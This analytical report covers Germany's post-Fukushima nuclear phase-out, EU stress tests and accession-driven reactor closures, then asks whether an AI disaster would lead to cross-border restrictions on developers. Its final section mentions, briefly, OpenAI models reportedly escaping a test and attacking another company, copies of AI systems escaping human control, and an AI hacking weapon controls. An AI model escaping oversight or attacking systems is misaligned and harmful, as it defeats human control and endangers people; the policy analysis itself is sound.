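The court gave parliament until June 2018 to repair the law. Parliament passed an amendment that July, but it never took effect because it depended on approval from the European Commission. Vattenfall filed another complaint and won again. In an order published in November 2020, the court told lawmakers that they still had not done what it required in 2016 (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). Under the failed amendment, the companies would not have known their exact compensation until 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

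Unlike its German competitors, Vattenfall was a foreign investor, so it could also bring a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border investments in energy. In 2012 it took Germany to the World Bank's arbitration centre in Washington and demanded about €4.7 billion. DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* reported in 2016 that a decision might come in mid-2017, but the case was still open in 2021.

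In March 2021 the government and the four companies settled. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* gives the amounts:

| Company | Compensation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Allowances it could not use |
| RWE | €880 million | Mainly allowances it could not use, plus some devalued investments |
| EnBW | €80 million | Devalued investments |
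| E.ON | €42.5 million | Devalued investments |
| Total | About €2,428 million | |

In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including the arbitration in Washington. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, told S&P Global that the deal was "a conservative implementation of the court decisions" that was acceptable in the end. Vattenfall had received about 30 percent of the amount it claimed in the arbitration.

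E.ON's share looks very small compared with the several hundred million euros it had invested, probably because the court protected only spending from roughly the three months before the moratorium. On the rough figures above, the whole settlement was less than half the revenue a single large reactor might have earned in 12 more years.

### Whether Fukushima caused the phase-out

*Fukushima and German Energy Policy 2005*, by Growitsch and Höffler, notes that many people see Fukushima as a turning point in German policy, or at least a major accelerator. This is right only if the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes would have survived without the accident. The speed of the change is strong evidence that it would have. Chancellor Merkel, who had fought for the extension the previous autumn, suspended it three days after the earthquake, and nothing else that week had made reactors less profitable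 or electricity less necessary. The next federal election was two and a half years away, and she won it.

But the extension was already vulnerable. The opposition parties rejected it, and five states had challenged it before the Constitutional Court in February 2011. After the 2013 election Merkel governed with the Social Democrats, who had helped write the first phase-out and might well have demanded its return. In a passage of her memoirs quoted by Sonnenseite, she wrote that trying to promote nuclear energy while keeping social peace had been "doomed to failure from the outset". Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, since it makes her reversal look less abrupt.

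A competing explanation is that the government returned to a popular policy because it was about to lose an election. Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state with four reactors, voted on 27 March 2011, less than two weeks after the moratorium began. Merkel's party had governed there since 1953. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with business leaders, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, said that pressure from the coming state elections meant decisions were not always rational. The business federation that took the minutes called them inaccurate.

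After the Christian Democrats lost the Baden-Württemberg election and a Green became the state's premier, Merkel could have let the moratorium run out in June. Her government made the closures permanent instead, which suggests that the election alone does not explain the phase-out. She may have been trying to avoid further defeats, but even then the pressure on her came largely from the accident, because nuclear power would hardly have mattered so much in the election without it. Nohrstedt found a similar mix of foreign accident and party self-interest in Sweden after Three Mile Island.

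The 2002 law is a stronger alternative explanation for the closures than the election is. The final closure date hardly changed from the one expected under that law, and the main damage was the early closure of eight reactors and the allowances that RWE and Vattenfall could not use. Compared with the extension granted by the law of December 2010, the operators lost an average of 12 years per plant. Fukushima therefore very probably caused the immediate closures and the loss of the extension, but Germany had already decided to end nuclear power before the accident. Chernobyl may have contributed to that decision, since the Social Democrats adopted a nuclear exit as party policy a few months after it, in 1986.

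The old law also made the reversal easier. Merkel's opponents had already written a plan for closing the reactors, so she did not have to design one or persuade them to accept it. A government without such a plan would have found it much harder to close all its country's reactors, whatever its voters thought about the accident.

### The social cost

The closures also harmed the public. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how other plants would have run if the closed reactors had kept operating. They found that coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They concluded that the closures would seem worthwhile only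 to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

A 2019 draft by Jarvis and colleagues gave a much larger estimate of about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from air pollution deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) spread that number, along with the draft's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. At the exchange rate of the time, $12 billion was nearly €11 billion, so even the top of the published range is about a quarter lower. The total depends on the value placed on a life. The draft's figures imply about $7.6 million per death (70 percent of $12 billion divided by 1,100), and halving that value would cut the total by about 35 percent.

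The estimate is consistent with the fall in Germany's coal use over the decade, which defenders of the phase-out can point out. Wind and solar power grew quickly in that time, and they could have displaced coal sooner if the reactors had stayed open. The defenders' objection would be stronger if the phase-out had caused much of the growth in renewables, but Merkel told parliament in June 2011 that the renewable energy targets were those her government had already adopted in 2010, when it was extending the reactors' lives.

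Two other objections are stronger. First, a comparison with reactors that keep running attributes the whole cost to the phase-out, but several of them would have closed in the same years under the 2002 law, so only part of the cost is due to Fukushima. Second, members of the ethics commission who rejected nuclear power categorically would not accept the method, because it multiplies the damage from an accident by its probability. Their view is harder to defend when the alternative turns out to be coal. The commission had assumed that the replacement would be less dangerous than nuclear power, but much of it was not, at least in the first years.

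### Germany's position in 2026

German leaders now regret the decision but say they cannot undo it. Zimová's *German chancellor* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat like Merkel, called the phase-out a "major strategic mistake" in January 2026. It adds that the last three plants were supplying only about 5 percent of the country's electricity when they closed. In March Merz called the exit "irreversible" (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree*, 2026). His energy minister, Katherina Reiche, ruled out a return to conventional reactors the same month. Defence24 writes that the government's immediate response to a new energy shock was to turn to more gas and possibly coal.

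The main obstacle to a restart is that all the closed reactors are at some stage of decommissioning (World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). A group of former plant managers and other nuclear experts disagrees with Merz and told the government in June that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). The far-right AfD had proposed a restart in parliament in March, the Taiwanese news agency CNA reported. In November the expert council of the think tank R21 also called for a larger role for nuclear energy (Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026)).

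E.ON and RWE are still selling assets left over from the phase-out. They jointly own a third of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, and have no further use for the stake. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reported on 13 November that the German government wanted to take a one-third stake for geostrategic reasons. On 4 December, Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) described Germany as the big remaining question in Europe's return to nuclear power. It quoted a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist who had said of Germany, "We are following them," when defending Spain's planned closures in 2024.

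## European stress tests and the closure of plants that shared a design

Germany closed reactors that its own experts said did not share Fukushima's weaknesses, so the design of those plants did not protect their operators. But regulators across the European Union tested every reactor after Fukushima and ordered none shut because of the results. Some years earlier, the EU had required three countries that wanted to join to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, while Russia kept reactors of the same types running.

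### How the stress tests worked

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the European Council of EU heads of government asked for a safety review of all the EU's nuclear plants. It left the design of the review to the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together national regulators. They agreed on a specification two months later.

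An ordinary safety assessment mostly checks that a plant can survive the events its designers planned for. The stress tests examined how much worse an event would have to be before the plant lost control of its fuel. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012), the tests covered three subjects, all based on what had gone wrong in Japan. The first was extreme earthquakes, floods and weather. The second was the loss, from any cause, of electricity, of the water or air that carries away a plant's heat, or of both together. The third was severe accident management, which is what staff can still do once safety systems have failed and the fuel may melt. Engineers also had to look for "cliff edges", points at which a slightly worse event would do far more damage, such as a flood just high enough to spill over a wall and disable every generator at once.

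Operators assessed their own plants between June and October 2011 and proposed improvements. National regulators checked this work, added requirements where they saw fit and finished their reports by the end of December. From January to April 2012, more than 70 reviewers from 24 European countries, most of them experienced regulators, examined the national reports. They sent over 2,000 written questions and questioned each country's representatives during two weeks of meetings in Luxembourg. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant. A regulator could comment on the report about its country, but the visiting team had the final word. France's nuclear regulator, ASN (2012), put the total effort at 500 person-years.

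Seventeen countries took part in the stress tests voluntarily: the 14 EU members with working plants, Lithuania, Switzerland and Ukraine. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) counts 132 operating reactors in the EU, 13 more that had closed, 15 in Ukraine and five in Switzerland. The reviewers visited only 23 sites, so they assessed most plants from documents. But ENSREG published the reports, whereas WANO never publishes its peer reviews.

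The tests did not cover evacuation, although campaigners asked the reviewers to include it. The Commission acknowledged that 111 EU reactors each had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres, but offered only a separate study. A different group of officials considered terrorism but did not look at individual plants.

### What the reviewers found

The Commission's summary of the defects, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), covers all 145 EU reactors, whatever their type:

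| Shortcoming | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
| Earthquake instruments missing or in need of improvement | 121 |
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive widespread devastation | 81 |
| Guidelines for severe accidents missing or incomplete | 79 |
| Earthquake study did not use the recommended minimum level of shaking | 65 |
| Flood risk not calculated to modern standards | 62 |
| Earthquake risk not calculated to modern standards | 54 |
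| No passive protection against hydrogen explosions | 40 |
| No filtered vent to relieve pressure in the reactor's containment | 32 |
| No backup control room for emergencies | 24 |
| An hour or less to restore safety functions after a total loss of power | 5 |

Some of these numbers look worse than they are. The 145 include eight reactors that Germany had already shut and the two at Ignalina, which had stopped before the accident. Most of the 121 plants listed for poor earthquake instruments did have some instruments, and the Commission found only 10 reactors with none. The smallest number in the table, five, is the most alarming, because staff at those reactors would have very little time to prevent the fuel from overheating. The Commission's full report, published the same day, gives the number as four, in two countries.

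The modern standard is to plan for the worst flood or earthquake that engineers expect in 10,000 years. This is reasonable even for plants that run for 40 years, because the EU had 58 nuclear sites. If floods at different sites are independent, the chance that at least one site will have a 10,000-year flood within 40 years is roughly one in five. For a 1,000-year flood, the chance is about nine in ten. Blandford and May make the same argument about the world's reactors as a whole, and conclude that even once-in-a-thousand-year events justify spending money.

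The European Commission found that many plants had still not adopted protective measures that governments agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Blandford and May noticed that, after accidents, operators more often adopt changes that also make a plant run better, such as clearer procedures, than changes that cost money immediately and only protect against a disaster that may never happen, such as flood defences.

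### Why no plant had to close

The national regulators concluded that no plant in Europe needed to shut for technical reasons. The Commission could not overrule them, because the safety of each plant is legally a national responsibility. This meant the regulators were judging plants they had allowed to run.

Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) objected that some of these regulators were not independent of the bodies that promote or operate nuclear power, a problem that had also been a central weakness in Japan. The Commission partly agreed, and called the EU's rules on regulators' independence "minimal". WISE, an anti-nuclear network, complained that the reviewers had listed weaknesses without giving an overall verdict on each plant, and that ENSREG had no say over licence extensions, even for the oldest plants. These are good reasons not to treat the results as proof that the plants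 were safe, but they don't show that any particular reactor should have closed.

ASN agreed that no shutdown was necessary but criticized the Commission's report the day after it came out. It said the Commission had written the report without the regulators and had ignored important recommendations, such as preparing for accidents in several reactors on one site and bringing in outside help quickly. The report does mention both in its main text, though not in its list of main recommendations. The dispute was probably partly about who had the authority to assess French plants.

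### What the upgrades cost

The European Commission estimated that improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion for all 132. It based these figures on estimates by the regulator in France, which had more than a third of the reactors, and warned that national plans might change them. Even the lower total averages about €76 million per reactor, more than twice the minimum.

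At 2011 German prices, the upgrades would cost a large reactor between three weeks and five months of revenue, whereas Germany's operators lost an average of 12 years of operation per plant. An expense of this size can still lead a barely profitable reactor to close, as it helped to do in Sweden. The Commission thought the expense would matter much less for future plants, because the best new designs already included most of the protection.

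### Whether the tests were a punishment

A year after the Fukushima accident, operators in countries such as Finland and Spain faced bills because of TEPCO, but the bills were for fixing weaknesses in their own plants. Most of the work was needed to meet standards that experts had recommended before Fukushima, so the accident mainly changed when operators had to pay for that work. Operators in the four countries that already had protected, fully independent backup systems presumably had less to buy, whereas a punishment for the accident would have hit good and bad plants alike.

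Operators may also have gained from the stress tests. The Commission wrote at the start of its report that public confidence in nuclear power depends on steady improvements in safety. In an interview with Madsen in *Building Trust in Nuclear's Safety Culture*, WANO's chairman, Tom Mitchell, described the industry's efforts since Fukushima to rebuild trust in its technology, regulators and operators. A company that wants to run a reactor for another 20 years can point to a public report in which foreign experts questioned its regulator and found no reason for closure.

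It is much harder to show that this changed any government's decision. Germany and Italy decided in June 2011, when operators had only just begun their assessments, and Switzerland and Belgium went ahead with their restrictions after taking part in the tests. France, Finland and most of the other countries that kept nuclear power had shown little sign of wanting to close their reactors at once. A government that was about to close its plants and changed its mind after reading the results would be good evidence that the tests won consent, but it is hard to name one.

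The tests plausibly had a more modest benefit for operators. They gave cautious governments a respectable reason to postpone any decision for a year, by which time the accident was no longer on the front pages. WISE argued that the tests were "far from restoring faith" in nuclear safety, but an operator that only needed time could benefit even if the tests persuaded nobody.

### The 2014 directive

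The EU then turned parts of this one-off exercise into law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) amended the Nuclear Safety Directive of 2009 and gave member states until August 2017 to comply. It requires regulators to be independent of bodies that promote or use nuclear power, and it requires operators to reassess the safety of each plant at least every ten years.

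It also sets a common safety objective. Plants must be able to avoid radioactive releases that come too early for emergency measures to work, or that are too large for protective measures to be limited in area or time. The objective applies in full to plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, it only guides "reasonably practicable" improvements. A strict duty to match new reactors could have closed many of these older plants.

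At least every six years, starting in 2017, member states must each examine one technical subject at their plants and let the others review the results. The first round, from 2017 to 2019, dealt with ageing equipment (ENSREG's leaflet *Second topical peer review*), and the second dealt with fire. Twenty-two countries took part in the second round, and nobody found a critical deficiency, according to ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025). Britain joined although it had left the EU, and its regulator has now published an action plan in response (ONR's *Regulator confirms UK nuclear fire safety standards are robust following European-wide review* (2026)).

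Fukushima therefore still creates work for European operators 15 years later, on subjects that have little to do with tsunamis. The Council justified the reviews partly as "a good means of building confidence". It also advised against using them to rank plants by safety, so the public can read about each country's weaknesses but gets no ranking of operators. The public may not mind, since interest fell after a well-attended meeting in 2021, although ENSREG had expected fire to attract attention. People may have come to trust the plants, or may have stopped thinking about them.

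### Eight reactors closed for EU membership

The stress tests imposed moderate costs on operators with every type of reactor. The EU's earlier treatment of Soviet-designed plants was far harsher and more selective. Lithuania agreed to close both reactors at Ignalina, Slovakia the two at Bohunice V1, and Bulgaria units 1 to 4 at Kozloduy. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) states that these closures were a condition of joining the EU.

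Of the eight closed reactors, only Ignalina's were RBMKs, the design used at Chernobyl. Marinescu (2016) notes in *Working document on ECA Special Report 22/2016 (Discharge 2015)* that the Bulgarian and Slovak plants had water-water reactors. These six reactors had no graphite and were an early model with safety problems of their own. All eight were old Soviet reactors that the EU considered impossible to upgrade ("non-upgradeable" in a European Parliament summary).

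Lithuania had the most to lose, because Ignalina was producing about 70 percent of its electricity, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finance deal for Ignalina closure*. Closing Unit 1 was a condition for starting EU membership talks, and the country could not join with the first group in 2004 without setting a closure date for Unit 2. The government gave way in June 2002 after years of pressure. VOA's *Lithuania Agrees to Shut Down Chernobyl-Style Nuclear Plant by 2009* (2002) described the plant as the main obstacle to membership.

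Unit 1 shut on the last day of 2004, and the deadline for Unit 2 was the end of 2009. Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe yes nuclear no* reports that the units had been due to run until 2014 and 2017, so the operator lost about 17 years of operation across the two. It also reports that Lithuanians were generally satisfied with nuclear power. Domestic politics explains most of the phase-outs in Western Europe, but Lithuania closed this plant because of a foreign demand, even though it wanted to keep it.

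The EU paid for part of the damage. Lithuanian and EU officials both called the initial package of about €500 million "a good deal". EU aid to all three countries totaled €2.85 billion between 1999 and 2013, according to the European Parliament summary. Agence Europe's *Worrying financing delays and deficits in projects to dismantle nuclear power stations* reports that auditors estimated the cost of decommissioning the eight reactors at no less than €5.7 billion and possibly €11.4 billion. The operators would have had to dismantle their plants eventually, so early closure did not create that whole bill, but it brought the bill forward and took away income that could have helped to pay it.

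### The same reactors in Russia

Electricity Forum's *Leningrad reactor 3 receives extension to 2025* says the EU was not satisfied with the changes engineers had made to the surviving RBMKs after Chernobyl and "directed" the closure of Ignalina. The EU could withhold membership from Lithuania, but it could not literally direct the closure, since Lithuania was free to stay outside the Union. Russia had 11 RBMKs of its own but was not applying to join, so the EU had nothing comparable to withhold from it.

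Russia also kept its early water-water reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Russia* lists Kola 1 and 2, which are of the same model as the closed Bulgarian and Slovak units, among the reactors that have received longer licences. Putting the two groups of countries side by side helps to separate the effect of design from the effect of bargaining power:

| Soviet reactor type | Countries joining the EU | Russia |
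|---|---|---|
| RBMK | Closed both at Ignalina | Modified them and extended their licences |
| Early water-water model | Closed two at Bohunice and four at Kozloduy | Extended their licences |
| Later water-water models | Kept them, including four in Slovakia and two in Bulgaria | Kept them |

In the countries joining the EU, which reactors closed depended on their design. Slovakia and Bulgaria had to close their oldest Soviet-designed reactors but kept newer ones, which were not ordered to close after the stress tests of 2011 and 2012. But design does not explain why an RBMK closed in Lithuania while another kept running near St Petersburg. The best explanation is that Lithuania badly wanted to join the EU, and the EU could refuse it membership.

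Bulgarian and Slovak operators lost six reactors, although they had no part in the Chernobyl accident and owned no RBMKs. The Russian industry, the main heir of the organisation that had designed Chernobyl, lost none to foreign pressure. If the aim was to punish those responsible for the accident, the closures hit the wrong operators. It is also uncertain how much Chernobyl contributed to these closures. The accident made Western governments much more nervous about Soviet engineering, but they might have objected to these reactors anyway once they could inspect them.

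The fact that no RBMK has had another disaster is weaker evidence for Russia's defenders than it seems. Eleven reactors running for most of 40 years make about 400 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, which no European regulator would accept, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of getting through 400 reactor-years without one. The record rules out a very high risk of catastrophe, but it is too short to show whether the EU was too strict.

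Seven RBMKs still run, all in Russia (Kraev, 2026, *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years*). The World Nuclear Association expects the last to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*, 2026). They are closing because of age, and the Russian state company Rosatom is building or planning newer reactors to replace them at Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk. Lithuania said it was willing to build another reactor if outsiders paid, but it has not built one. Leningrad 4 is about six years older than Lithuania's Ignalina 2, but its new licence lets it run until 2030, 21 years after Ignalina 2's deadline to close.

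## The arguments over whether an AI disaster would restrict developers in other countries

Russia could keep its RBMK reactors running because the EU had nothing to withhold from it. A government that wants to restrict AI after a disaster may likewise have little power over companies that train it abroad. The dispute over how a disaster would affect AI companies is partly about this problem and partly about whether governments would want to restrict AI.

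People who work on AI risk call an event a "warning shot" if it makes a larger future danger clear to the public and governments without being the full catastrophe. Many expect a warning shot to lead to regulation, but few say which companies the rules would cover. Cross-border shared fate would require a government to restrict a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) that had no part in the disaster and is based outside the culprit's country.

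### The case that restrictions would spread

The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that an AI disaster would curtail research because people could blame an industry for it. It disagrees with people who expect governments to neglect the lessons of an AI disaster as they neglected those of COVID-19. The post considers a pandemic the wrong comparison because it is a natural event and no industry has to answer for it. Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, but people could blame the nuclear industry. By the post's account, activists then won rules so strict that new American plants no longer made economic sense. If the media could blame one AI company for millions of deaths, the post predicts "a near shutdown of AI research", and perhaps of much venture capital too.

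The next premise is that the public would need little persuading. In American polls reported by Fortune (2026), at least 71 percent of people opposed having a data centre built near them, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI companies as in "full panic" about public opinion. Much of the hostility to data centres is unrelated to catastrophe, since 77 percent of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices. But it is already directed at the industry as a whole, because someone who signs a petition against a data centre may not know or care whose models will run there.

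A disaster could turn this dislike into law. CNAS expects that a single large incident in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could create public support for "overly burdensome regulation". Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* summarises reporting in The Economist that AI executives have similar fears. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, goes further and compares the danger to the Hindenburg disaster of 1937, which he says "destroyed global interest in airships". Trout calls the industry's reputation a collective action problem, in which a developer bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its competitors.

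At least one AI executive reportedly expects such a reaction. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the head of a leading AI company told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that he did not expect governments to step in until there was "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered that the best case, because without such a disaster a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe could follow. Russell told the same story to NDTV at a summit in India. He did not name the executive, so others cannot ask him what kind of regulation he had in mind.

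Russell also says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if everyone else does. A chief executive in that position would want the restrictions to cover companies that had done nothing wrong, because those companies would keep racing if governments punished only the culprit.

*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, expects a "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027. He imagines an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes a massive brownout. *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a separate scenario in which the financial system fails for a week. Hinton thinks such an event would make world leaders take notice, but he excluded President Trump, a large exception because several of the leading developers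 are American.

These writers support their other premises better than the premise that restrictions would cross borders, which needs the most support. The forum post is mostly about the US Congress and American companies. Its main precedent, Three Mile Island, is a poor guide to what would happen in other countries, since Csereklyei found no clear worldwide effect of that accident on reactor building. CNAS warns that if the United States slowed down after an incident, China could "leapfrog" it, in which case the accident would help a foreign competitor rather than harm it. But CNAS also describes one way the harm could spread. It says a disaster would discredit the American approach to AI abroad, and other governments might then prefer the EU's stricter rules.

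*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the restrictions become international. Governments manage to shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. They recognise that worse could follow, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs, with inspections to check compliance. The paper presents this scenario as plausible, but not as its main prediction.

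A better argument for spread starts from how AI companies do business. A nuclear operator mostly sells power in one region and answers to one national regulator, while a frontier developer sells the same model in dozens of countries. A rule that the EU makes for its own market therefore also binds American and Chinese companies that want European customers. Developers also need advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. A government with influence over that supply could refuse chips to foreign developers, much as the EU could refuse membership to Lithuania. Russell has proposed that manufacturers build a security lock into chips that nobody can remove, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Such a lock would affect buyers in every country.

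### The case that restrictions would stop at the border

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* for Foreign Policy in the summer of 2026, after two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. He objected on practical grounds that the available controls, including export limits on chips, kill switches and a pause in research, are all futile. Most apply in only one country, and most do not affect models that people run on their own computers. He put any American lead at a few months and noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI gives away Kimi K3, a model that rivals the American ones.

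Schneier added that a weaker model can match a stronger one if it has a better "harness", the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. The Czech company Aisle had used this method with a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. He concluded that any regulation would have to be global, which he thought close to impossible. Russell, who wants strict regulation, agrees that nobody can contain a downloadable model once it is in circulation.

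This argument gives strong reason to think that controls would fail to keep people safe, but weaker reason to think that developers would escape them. Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima protected nobody from a tsunami, but E.ON still lost its reactors. Similarly, a ban on selling powerful models could ruin the companies that obeyed it, even if every downloaded copy stayed in use.

A government might hesitate to restrict AI companies, though, if it expected them to leave. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues, but does not prove, that this is the main obstacle to national AI rules, because development can move to countries with looser ones. Germany did not face this problem with E.ON, whose reactors could not be moved to another country.

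The doubters' other main reason is rivalry between states. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race at all. In the model, two rivals, which could be countries or companies, compete to be the first to deploy AI that far exceeds human abilities. The winner gets nearly everything, but if the AI goes wrong, both suffer equally.

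As an illustration, suppose that winning is worth 100, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and a disaster does 2,000 in damage to each side. A country that deploys first can expect 90 − 200 = −110. If it waits, its rival deploys instead, and it can expect 0 − 200 = −200. Both results are losses, but deploying is better by 90. If the damage to each side is 20,000, the results are −1,910 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 90 because each country suffers the damage whichever one causes it.

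Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. This assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whom Tan cites, found that both sides can settle on restraint if the expected damage is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they were describing the choice before a race begins. According to Tan, a race that has already started could be stopped by making whoever deploys liable for the damage to both sides, or by making the winner share the prize. Neither seems likely between the United States and China today, but a disaster might change that.

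Rivals also distrust each other's safety proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them blames the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on the Soviet belief that it would cement American dominance. China could easily see an American proposal to limit AI in the same way, especially if American companies were ahead at the time. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously, but cautions against using them as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

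### What has led to international agreements before

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy can change suddenly when three things that usually develop separately come together: people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution, and the political mood favours action. This opens a "policy window", usually for a short time, and someone has to be ready to push a proposal before it closes.

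The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made governments more willing to regulate AI for a time. Several founded AI safety institutes, but the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, produced only a non-binding declaration. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that two years later Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. The paper also reports signs in mid-2026 that worries about cybersecurity were changing governments' attitudes again.

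A historical comparison based on Kingdon's idea covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and recent epidemics. It suggests that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions are already in place. AI meets few of them at present:

| Condition | Chernobyl | A disaster caused by frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted body that can bring governments together and draft a treaty | The IAEA, which the Soviet Union had already joined | No body with comparable standing |
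| A clear cause | Fallout that led back to one Soviet reactor | Possible confusion between the model, its user and an attacker |
| Harm in several countries | Contamination across Europe | Likely if the system spreads or attacks over the internet |
| Governments with compatible interests | Pressure from abroad and a new Soviet policy of openness | Competition between the United States and China |
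| A solution ready for use | Rules on reporting accidents and sending help | Many proposals, most of them hard to verify |

After Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding conventions within five months. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty. Scientists first warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol only in 1987, two years after the ozone hole was discovered. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. COVID-19 killed far more people than any of these, but countries disputed its origin and took more than three years to agree on a treaty, which the United States did not join. There are so few cases that the five conditions are only a rough guide.

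AI developers could lose business in many countries without a treaty if enough governments reacted separately. Italy and Germany closed their nuclear reactors without one, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl did not lead to any closures. Governments would need a treaty mainly to restrict developers whose own governments wanted to leave them alone.

### Whether the cause would be clear

Soviet and foreign experts argued for years about who or what was to blame for Chernobyl, but everybody soon knew which reactor had exploded. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that after an AI incident, it may be unclear whether the system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer was responsible. It cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 (57 percent) were attributed to people acting maliciously. A government might respond to such incidents by pursuing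 criminals and leaving developers alone.

One commenter on the forum post doubts that regulation would follow a disaster, and imagines a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In this scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists, human hackers or an accident. A year later, there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but nobody knows which one, and the disaster is no longer news.

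That is right if people doubt that AI was involved. The effect could be quite different if they were sure an AI was responsible but could not find out whose it was. The industry could not distance itself from the developer responsible, and every developer would be under suspicion. Developers that have not had accidents should therefore want good records of which system did what, although the developer responsible may not.

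### Whether the harm would cross borders

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that if many copies of an AI system escaped human control, they would almost certainly not stay within one country. Chernobyl's fallout also crossed borders. Governments may react even to an accident that did not harm their own country, as Germany's did after Fukushima.

An AI disaster would give other countries even more reason to worry than a reactor accident does, because copies of a model are identical, while reactors differ in design. A French hospital could be using the same model that had just caused a disaster in Japan. That would justify banning the model, but it would justify restricting other companies' models only if they had the same weakness. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because even experts find it hard to see why a model behaves as it does.

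A national ban also protects a country less from AI than from reactor accidents. A country that closes its reactors removes most of the danger on its own territory, though not the danger from its neighbours' plants. If it bans AI training, foreign AI systems can still attack it over the internet. Governments therefore have less reason to restrict their own developers and more reason to seek limits abroad, where they have less power to impose them.

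### Whether governments think they can do without AI

A government that gives up frontier AI has no comparable replacement unless it buys from the foreign developers it feared. Italy and Germany replaced their reactors with other sources of electricity, although Germany's switch caused heavy pollution from coal. Airships, Wooldridge's example, also had a substitute, since passengers could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane.

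A disaster might increase demand for AI, whereas a reactor accident never gave anyone a reason to want more reactors. An electricity company that had just lost its grid to an AI attack would have a very good reason to buy an AI system that could find its remaining weaknesses. Schneier argues that defenders need the best models available because attackers will have them anyway, and he wants the US government to promise not to ban models that are good at hacking.

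The armed forces would probably get an exemption too. One reply to the forum post points out that governments regulated civilian nuclear power but largely exempted military uses of nuclear technology. It suggests that after an AI incident, governments might stop the public from buying powerful chips while AI laboratories continued as before.

These arguments are stronger for AI that people already use than for new models. Voters would notice if a government took away a tool they needed at work, but most would not notice if it stopped companies from training a new model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes limits on the development of frontier systems, which would probably leave systems like today's in use. Blocking new nuclear plants was also easier than closing existing ones.

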